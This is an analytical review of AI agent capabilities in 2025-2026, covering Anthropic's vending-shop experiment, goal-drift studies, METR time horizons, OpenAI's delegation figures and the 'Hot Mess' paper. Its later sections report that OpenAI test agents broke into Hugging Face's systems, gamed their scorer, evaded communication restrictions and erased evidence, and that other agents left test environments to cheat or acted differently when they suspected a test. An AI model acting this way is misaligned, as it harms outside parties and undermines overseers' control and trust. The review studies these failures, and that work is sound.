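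Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, it bought a large number of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount although they made up nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

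On 31 March 2025 Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. It then claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the family in The Simpsons, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer. When employees objected that it had no body, it sent alarmed emails to Anthropic's security team. The episode ended after Claudius noticed that the date was 1 April and made up a meeting in which someone had told it this was all a prank. Anthropic could not say what caused the episode or why it ended.

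Anthropic blamed many of the mistakes on a lack of tools and on Claude's training as a helpful assistant, which it said made Claude too willing to grant requests. The training matters more for the question of goals, because Claude could state its goal and agree that discounts worked against it, but then still gave the next customer one. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes the same weakness in the company's other vending agents. None of them had made a meaningful profit, although staff intervened regularly.

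By December the shop was doing much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on the second phase, says that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, while the business had grown to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London. The researchers had made several kinds of changes:

- Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later 4.5, replaced Sonnet 3.7, without any special training as a shopkeeper.
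- The agent got a customer database, a web browser, reminders, a way to collect payment before ordering, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost.
- New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before it answered a request.
- Two more agents joined the business, a chief executive called Seymour Cash and a designer of printed clothing called Clothius.

Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. The chief executive agent helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved roughly eight requests for lenient treatment for each one it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Both ran on the same model, so the chief executive had most of the weaknesses it was supposed to correct. The designer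 agent had a separate job and made a profit on many products.

It isn't possible to say how much of the recovery came from the new models, because Anthropic kept changing the models, tools and instructions over the same months. The customers had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, which made the job easier.

The agents remained easy to mislead. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such deals. When Claudius heard of thefts, it offered the person who reported them a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below the legal minimum wage. An employee also convinced it, with no evidence, that a colleague named Mihir had been elected chief executive.

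Anthropic then invited journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* to test the system in their newsroom. Futurism reports that two agents there started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business. The shop's improvement in San Francisco evidently depended partly on who its customers were.

### Measuring goal drift directly

In the shop, pleasing customers competed with the assigned goal, but nobody controlled how strongly. Arike and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of competition experimentally in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. An agent manages a portfolio of shares over a series of simulated quarters. Its assigned goal is either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, and the available companies fall into two groups, one suited to each goal. The simulation then pressures the agent to pursue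 the other goal. In some versions, it must pursue the competing goal for a while, as a means to an end, and then return to the original one.

Arike and colleagues scored drift in two ways:

- Drift through action: the agent buys shares that suit the competing goal, or saves its money when its own goal calls for investing.
- Drift through inaction: after a period of working toward the competing goal, the agent fails to sell the shares it bought for that purpose.

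The second score detects a failure that is easy to miss. For example, an agent with the goal of cutting emissions might first have to raise money, and buy shares in an oil company to do so. If it later puts all new money into solar power but keeps the oil shares, every new decision looks right while the portfolio still serves the earlier purpose of raising money.

Every model tested drifted from its goal to some degree. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a scaffold, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift tended to grow as the context got longer and the models increasingly copied patterns in it. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, except that the models were influenced by their earlier choices rather than their earlier errors.

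Claude 3.5 Sonnet also closed its vending business and reported the daily fee to the FBI. It could keep to a written goal despite a competing one, yet still abandon a goal when it misread the situation. Resisting competing goals and recovering from mistakes are evidently separate abilities, and testing one reveals little about the other.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reused the same trading task with a wider range of models and added a second task, in which the agent orders patients waiting in an emergency room. Drift in this task is the number of pairs of patients in the wrong order. The researchers strengthened the instructions so that an agent could not drift merely because its goal was ambiguous. They also changed the trading score to depend on the state of the portfolio at each step. If an agent corrects a bad purchase, its score returns to zero, whereas a cumulative score would count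 the lapse until the end.

Many of the models still drifted when their context contained a record of a simulation in which the goal had switched, especially in longer simulations. The scores and instructions differed from those behind the 2025 figures, so the results can't be compared directly. But they show that newer models could still be influenced by their own record, even with clear instructions and credit for recovering.

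### What a few runs can establish

Most of these trials consist of very few runs. A model that breaks down in one run out of five on average still has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of completing five runs without a breakdown. Five successful years on Vending-Bench 2 therefore don't rule out a failure rate too high for a real shop. A single public run, such as a Pokémon stream or Claude's shop, can show that a success or a strange failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

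Small differences in the rankings mean little for the same reason. Andon Labs reports an average of $11,182 ± $2,094 for Opus 5 and $10,937 ± $1,181 for Opus 4.7, which are too close to show which model is better. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 ± $1,074, and its lead over both is far more convincing.

It is also hard to tell from the final balance why a model did well. *AutoVend* (2026) makes this point about business simulations in general. There are now many of these, including simulations of a supermarket and of several online shops that share a warehouse. Newer tests are designed to trace gains and losses to particular actions.

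A more recent problem is that models may recognise the simulation. Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the Vending-Bench paper, including that each product has a price elasticity and a reference price. According to 新智元, it treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as test questions. It placed small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thought this caution explained only part of the model's poor result, since it also bargained weakly and lost track of information.

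This suspicion is becoming common in other tests of Claude. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 that examined the model's internal states as well as its words. In 43% of the transcripts, investigators found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the suspicion changes behaviour. The same gap affects the vending scores, because a model that suspects a test might act more cautiously than in a real shop, as Fable 5.2 apparently did, or more recklessly because no real supplier can be harmed.

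## Research and office work given to agents in 2026

Much professional work has no numerical result like the bank balance of a simulated shop. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks, that the goal may change along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was any good. METR's time horizons come mostly from self-contained tasks that a program can score, so they may be a poor guide to such work. More direct evidence appeared in late 2026, when METR added tasks that only experts can judge, and OpenAI and Google published success rates for work inside their own companies.

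### METR's harder tasks

METR's earlier suite had too few long tasks to measure the newest models. The new suite includes tasks estimated to take people far longer, and some that are more open-ended. In a 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months (roughly 110 days). This is within the range that METR (2026) calculated in January for recent models.

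Two of the additions are judgment tasks. In one, a model designs an evaluation of AI systems and METR's researchers grade the design. In the other, models score philosophical arguments, which they did worse than people. METR had already tested conceptual reasoning in September, when it examined Claude Opus 5.5 with a dataset of rated arguments (METR, 2026).

The results on designing evaluations are harder to interpret. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. It also quotes METR's rating of newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if a design can pass the bar without being useful. The cautious reading is that the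 models' designs improved from clearly inadequate to marginal within a year.

The two verbal grades, given a year apart, show progress, but they are not enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Epoch AI found a similar limit when it studied whether progress has sped up. The three measures that showed an acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning has a clear result to reward. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

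### What OpenAI's researchers delegated

OpenAI's data come from tasks its researchers gave to coding agents. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

OpenAI estimated how many hours of human work each task would have required, grouped the tasks by length, and estimated the share in each group that agents had completed without help. An error in estimating a task's length can put it in the wrong group, and a lenient judgment of success raises the rate. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

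Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the company's September data needed at least one human intervention.

Success varied more with the kind of work than with its length. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same data.

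| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing the software that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Agents were more than twice as reliable at watching a training run as at launching one. A launch commits expensive computing time. Witkin noted, from METR's own list of differences between its tests and real work, that few of METR's older tasks required agents to use a limited resource economically. That may be one reason why benchmark results carry over so unevenly to real work.

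The differences also make the overall trend hard to interpret, because OpenAI's researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, as the company warns. If agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks, and researchers assign equal numbers of each, the overall success rate is 52%. If monitoring rises to three quarters of the assignments, the rate becomes 65.5% even though the agents have not improved. The opposite change is just as plausible, since people may give harder work to agents they trust more, and the overall rate would then understate the agents' progress.

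OpenAI's researchers found the agents valuable despite the failures. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, and more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once. When OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. An agent that fails half the time can still be worth using if its user can easily recognise and discard bad results.

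People still supplied most of the judgment. Staff credited humans with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one pretraining specialist said an agent had suggested important ones. Another thought people were still better at telling which ideas deserved attention but was not at all sure this would last.

### Nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmarks mislead. He estimated the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time inside AI companies. He got about nine minutes for Google, based on its published chart of success rates with its Gemini Argon model. He got 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising the success rates to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable assignments and for errors in the agents' tools.

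He then compared these lengths with what METR's benchmark would predict. METR had not measured all the models, so he used a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five points goes with a doubling of the 80% time horizon. The predicted horizons were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times the respective lengths above.

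Part of this contrast comes from the 80% threshold. OpenAI's two published success rates for October are enough to fit a rough curve of the kind METR uses. The curve here treats tasks of two to four hours as 2.8 hours long and tasks of four to eight hours as 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of those ranges. The curve for March uses the same midpoints.

| Month | Success on 2–4 hours | Success on 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
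|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied horizon at 50% success grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. The horizon at 80% success hardly grew, because agents improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, which made the October curve flatter. The 80% values are much less certain, since they come from extrapolating the curve to tasks of a few minutes, while the data cover only tasks of at least two hours.

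Ambiguous tasks affect the 80% figure most. If a fifth of the assignments were impossible because the request was unclear or a tool was broken, success on the feasible tasks in October would have been 57.5% and 43.75%. The same calculation would then raise the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 44, still only about a twelfth of the nine hours predicted from the benchmark. Naam made his own adjustment for this and says that the remaining uncertainty doesn't change any of his overall conclusions much.

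Expert speed could account for much of the rest. Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster than the newcomers whom METR times, which fits what METR found on its own software. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own specialists, a tenfold difference would reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold. If a fifth of the tasks are also impossible, the gap would almost close. Both assumptions are generous to the benchmark, though not absurd.

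An error in Naam's rule of thumb is a less likely explanation. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 25 points on the index. Epoch AI estimates that leading models have gained about 14 points a year, so that is nearly two years of progress.

His figures are therefore strong evidence that "nine hours" on METR's scale does not mean nine hours of an expert's job, but weaker evidence that models lack the skill METR measured. The AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario he criticises, had warned that benchmark times and real working times could differ greatly.

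The gap's growth matters more for forecasts than its present size. If the gap is 33-fold and real work improved as fast as the benchmark, doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach the benchmark's present level after five doublings, or about a year and a half. Naam argues from OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October that real work is improving much more slowly, but that period is only four months, and the data are least informative at the 80% threshold. OpenAI's 50% horizon also grew more slowly than METR's, doubling every five months, but that difference could have arisen because researchers delegated harder work as the agents improved.

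The dispute has become part of a wider argument about how soon AI will transform the economy. A critic of the essayist Richard Hanania had cited exponential growth in METR's horizons and other measures as evidence that the transformation will come very soon. Hanania replied with Naam's chart in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*. Extending the critic's trends, which are real, to whole jobs assumes that work nobody can score automatically will improve at the same rate, and results on METR's new judgment tasks do not yet support that assumption.

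### AI assistance at Anthropic

A company can also get a lot of work out of agents that rarely finish a project alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the development of Claude. Four researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal benchmark scores, compute budgets, staff surveys and other records, and interviewed about 15 employees.

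METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

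*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR as saying that research was faster "primarily via AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions". METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. A doubled pace of progress is therefore compatible with agents that still need people to choose the tasks and correct the results, as at OpenAI.

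*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR itself warns, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speedup. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Training compute is only one of those inputs, so their result does not directly contradict METR's.

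Anthropic's employees gave far higher numbers. In informal polls, users of the strongest internal model put themselves at around 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's speed is not the company's. Even an accurate answer of 12 could fit a doubling. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, such as waiting for experiments to finish, the whole process speeds up by a factor of only

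1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment that measured speedup directly instead of relying on people's impressions. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This was a pilot with one easily measured task, and it compared only the two AI models, so it does not show how either compares with working without AI.

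The larger problem with the Anthropic assessment is that outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a sceptic complains that the report is "missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, also calls for far more concrete evidence. Critics quoted there doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

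In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Because this conclusion was inconvenient for Anthropic, it is less likely that METR simply adopted the company's view, though this does not make up for the missing data.

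### Office and freelance projects

Research at an AI company is unusual office work, because the people who assign it know the agents' weaknesses better than almost anyone. Two benchmarks cover more ordinary jobs. *TheAgentCompany*, which Xu and colleagues published in December 2024, simulates a small software company with files, a project tracker and a chat system. Agents receive 175 tasks in areas such as programming, finance, administration and human resources, and may have to ask simulated colleagues for information.

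The best agent in the first tests, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24% of the tasks. A later agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about 30%. Some failures came from poor social skills. One agent could not find the person it had been told to contact in the chat system, so it renamed another user to match, which followed the wording of the instruction but defeated its purpose.

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety introduced in October 2025, tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including product animations, architectural plans and small video games. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than about 11 hours. Human evaluators judge whether a client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent in the original study, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

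The 2.5% result is much lower than a time horizon of several hours on METR's suite would suggest. The projects demand skills that programming tests leave out, such as judging how an animation looks, and the evaluators require a complete professional product, so a model can do most of a project well and still get no credit. These scores all come from 2024 and 2025 models, which are well behind those OpenAI's researchers used in October 2026, so they don't measure the present level of office automation.

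### Half a million lines of code and two rejected papers

The same unevenness is clearer in the largest projects of 2026. Agents took 11 days to port Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, the main programming language of websites. Porting means rewriting an existing program in another language or for another system while keeping its behaviour the same. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, so the agents ported an average of almost 49,000 lines a day.

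No chat model of 2023 could have come close to completing this port, and it is strong evidence against any general claim that language models cannot complete long projects. Porting also suits agents unusually well because the original program defines the correct result, so a developer can give both versions the same input and compare what they do. Many parts can be translated in parallel, so the port's length in lines or days overstates how many steps depended on each other, though the parts must still work together at the end.

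Agents that have to find new ideas need more than a clear measure of success. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Their 82 recorded improvements cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR had six models try to improve an already highly optimised version, with a budget of up to $10,000 for each run. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

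METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 for each further 1% improvement, so $10,000 would have bought roughly 4%. This estimate is very uncertain, partly because people spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR also calculated that agents are cheaper than people only up to a certain budget, which ranged from nothing to $3,300 depending on the model. The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be used, but that many were not very original.

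In open-ended research the agent also has to decide what would count as a good answer. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), with two case studies based on unpublished research for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted one of the two questions, with a similar outcome.

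Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and authors who have already answered a question may undervalue a different approach to it. The authors rejected what the agents produced, but the agents had managed the long sequence of writing code, running experiments and fixing what broke, which was where earlier models most often failed.

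## Whether the agents of 2026 match what theorists described

Agents managed long projects in 2026, but that alone does not make them the kind of agent that Omohundro, Bostrom, Ngo and Carlsmith described. The match also depends on four other questions from the theorists' accounts: whether a system keeps to a goal, chooses useful intermediate goals unprompted, understands its own situation, and has goals beyond those people gave it.

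### Completing long tasks

The answer to the first question is yes for work that a program can check. Agents have ported half a million lines of code, and Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Results on more demanding and more open-ended work are evidence against a general yes. According to The Decoder, METR has often seen agents solve simple, cheap tasks faster than people but fall behind as budgets and difficulty grow.

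Carlsmith described agents that not only work for long periods but also outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power. Mother Jones describes the leading models as already superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics, which comes close to his condition for research. Whether agents meet his condition for hacking is disputed. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who evaluate AI agents, write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology) that most cybersecurity practitioners blamed the AI companies for neglecting basic precautions and did not think the attack marked a new level of skill. Comparing such agents with the best human teams, on the same targets and with the same resources, would provide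 better evidence than reactions to the attack.

### Using abilities toward a goal

A model that fails a task may have worked toward the goal as well as it could. To separate effort from skill, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how well a model did each part of a task, predicted its score on the whole, and treated any shortfall as a lack of goal-directedness. Their measure is

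GD = (R − R_random) / (R_full − R_random),

where R is the model's average score, R_random is the average score for random choices, and R_full is the score the model would get if it used its abilities fully. A clumsy model that does its best scores 1, and a skilled model that acts at random scores 0.

The tasks involved simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but every reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. A single reading of an 8 cm block is typically off by about 0.8 cm, while the average of 16 readings is typically off by about 0.2 cm.

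The researchers asked each model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose this builder's towers average 17.2 cm and the model's own towers average 16.1 cm. Towers of two random blocks average 15 cm, so the model achieved 1.1 cm of the 2.2 cm improvement within its reach, which gives it a GD of 0.5.

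In a second task, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it also had to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all of this with measuring. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models released by early 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

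None of the models tested was fully goal-directed on the two tasks that required measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close that chance could explain the difference. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several readings, but didn't take them. GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when told which ones to build, but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan them.

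The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in mostly the same order on a test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that a model's goal-directedness is a fairly general trait. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they remained well below what its abilities allowed.

Most of the objections come from Everitt and colleagues themselves. The measure assumes that a model understands how the parts fit together. If it doesn't, poor planning would look like poor effort. The logs usually showed the right approach, but on three of the tasks the researchers had to nudge the models to look beyond their first idea. Developers may also have trained the models to be brief and finish promptly, in which case a model that stops measuring early is pursuing another goal it was trained for. Another possible objection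 is that working carefully on one part while attending to the others is itself a skill, which the separate tests do not measure.

The study covers only toy blocks and models without a scaffold. It also excludes reasoning models, which often invented the environment's responses. It is therefore good evidence that the chat models of early 2025 did not use all their abilities, but it provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. The best evidence of persistence in these later models is indirect. Models now run a simulated shop actively for a whole year, although newer models could still drift from their goal when their own record contained a change of goal. Nobody has published a comparable goal-directedness score for a current agent on a project that lasts days.

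### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Theorists worried about systems that pursue the wrong goal consistently. A model that misses its goal in a different way each time could still do damage, but it would be a different kind of danger. Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

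error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is the scatter around that average. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has only bias, while one that picks a different answer each time has mostly variance. The researchers defined "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 for consistent errors to 1 for random ones.

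Incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, is easiest to follow on SWE-bench. If a model's code passes one test with probability q, the average error is 1 − q. This error is the sum of bias², which is (1 − q)², and variance, which is q(1 − q). Dividing the variance by the error gives an incoherence of q. A test that the model always fails therefore has an incoherence of 0, and one that it fails one time in ten has an incoherence of 0.9.

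The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the openly available Qwen3 family. They repaired software and answered questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. In every setting, their errors became less consistent as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked about being disconnected.

Longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, so the researchers also compared the shorter half of the attempts at each question with the longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate on average but clearly less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy.

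In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned the correct goal faster than they learned to pursue it consistently. The researchers concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

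Critics objected first to the word "incoherence". RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, pointed out that incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how large the errors are. A model with tiny variance and even smaller bias counts as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as coherent. The SWE-bench arithmetic supports this criticism. A model that improves from passing a test half the time to nine times in ten makes a fifth as many errors, yet its incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

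In the discussion of RobertM's post, the paper's authors agreed that their wording had caused confusion and that parts of the text overstated the implications for superintelligence. They said they had measured only how consistent errors are across repeated attempts. They defended the link between this consistency and task length as extremely robust, and replied that a scheming model would show up as bias because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. But the method would not detect a schemer that answers correctly whenever people test it, because such a model makes no errors to analyze.

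*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the effect of length. Short arguments may make only one or two answers to a question look plausible, while longer arguments can make more of them look plausible. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model. Dividing the attempts at each question into two groups does not rule this out. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the basic finding but argues that the single measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

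The study also cannot show that inconsistent systems are weak. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, proposed in 2023 that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. By that formula, a system ten times as capable as another but half as coherent is five times as effective.

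### What the agents of July 2026 were pursuing

The attack on Hugging Face is the most informative case for the third question, whether agents choose useful intermediate goals unprompted. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible to solve. *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that the agents found ways to cheat, tried to get an automated evaluation system to accept the results, and divided up the work of studying it. The attack grew out of this research. *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that around 700 agents took part and that some tried to hide or erase the evidence.

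METR, which OpenAI invited to investigate, judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, although early accounts said they were trying to steal the answers. Either way, their goal came from the assigned task. Nobody had told them to enter another company's systems, but doing so could give them information that would help them pass.

The attack was one of many such incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor mention OpenAI agents that used an old website to communicate despite restrictions, and others that tried to upload malicious software to a public repository. Anthropic reported that its own agents had left their test environments to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

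These cases fit instrumental convergence well. Gaining access to outside systems, communicating privately and hiding evidence are useful for many different goals, and the agents did these things as a means to a high score. The cases are much stronger evidence than ChaosGPT in 2023, whose user had asked it to seek global dominance. But calling the behavior "unprompted" needs some qualification, because the tests were about cybersecurity and breaking into a system was close to the assigned activity. An impossible problem also leaves no legitimate way to succeed.

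Some agents wrote of "sacrificing" themselves for the swarm. This does not count against the theory, although Omohundro expected capable systems to protect themselves. He derived that drive from the system's goal, and an agent has much less reason to preserve itself when 700 peers are working on the same problem and can continue without it.

The case has two further weaknesses as evidence. METR's three investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to search the enormous record. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any. It is also unclear how often such agents stay within their limits. A controlled comparison would give the same agents solvable and unsolvable tasks, some unrelated to hacking, and count how often they look for forbidden ways to complete them. That would show how much of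 the behaviour was due to the unusual test rather than the agents themselves.

### Understanding their own situation

The answer to the fourth question is a clearer yes than it was in 2023, when a Claude agent tried to secure its own restart with a command that would have shut it down for good. The agents of July 2026 recognised that a system was grading them, treated one another as peers and studied how the grading worked. One agent correctly recognised that the attack exceeded its assignment, describing it as "outside intended scope" in written reasoning quoted in The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026). It continued anyway, reasoning that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same.

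Audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 and the behaviour of Claude Fable 5.2 in its simulated shop suggest that models also often recognise when they are being tested. This recognition can change what a model does, so it is more than the ability to answer questions about being an AI.

Hugging Face's own account, however, describes rather confused attackers. According to Newsbeast's *Αδέξιο και πρόχειρο, αλλά ασταμάτητο*, a Greek news report, the agents tried thousands of techniques at once and adapted quickly, but they also repeated completed steps, produced incoherent commands and covered their tracks poorly. Even so, Hugging Face took three days to discover them and rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure.

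Carlsmith's strategic awareness requires an agent to understand the effects of gaining or keeping power, not only to know about a test. The July agents planned around a scorer, which is a much smaller part of the world. Showing that agents meet the full condition would require plans that depend on a correct understanding of how the developer monitors, retrains or shuts down the model.

### Ends of their own

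The hardest question is whether models have goals that nobody gave them, and the July case has at least three possible explanations. The agents may simply have pursued their assigned task too far. Their training may have left them with a general tendency to seek high scores, whatever the instructions say. Or they may have sought a high score only as a means to some further goal.

No evidence from the case specifically supports the third explanation. The second has more support. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, argues in the Korea Times essay that reinforcement learning relentlessly optimises narrow measures such as test scores and task-completion rates, and that we should expect such training to produce cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on many of METR's software tasks, which also suggests a tendency that extends beyond a single test.

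Hägele and colleagues had allowed for failures of this kind. They divided bias into two parts,

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec.

The first part is the gap between a model's average behaviour and what its training rewarded. The second is the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers intended. They believed the second gap was negligible in their own tasks. But they warned that when developers reward the wrong thing, it could become the main source of error, because the other sources shrink as models improve. A swarm that converges on gaming its scorer looks like this kind of consistent error, although the agents exchanged messages and so were not independent.

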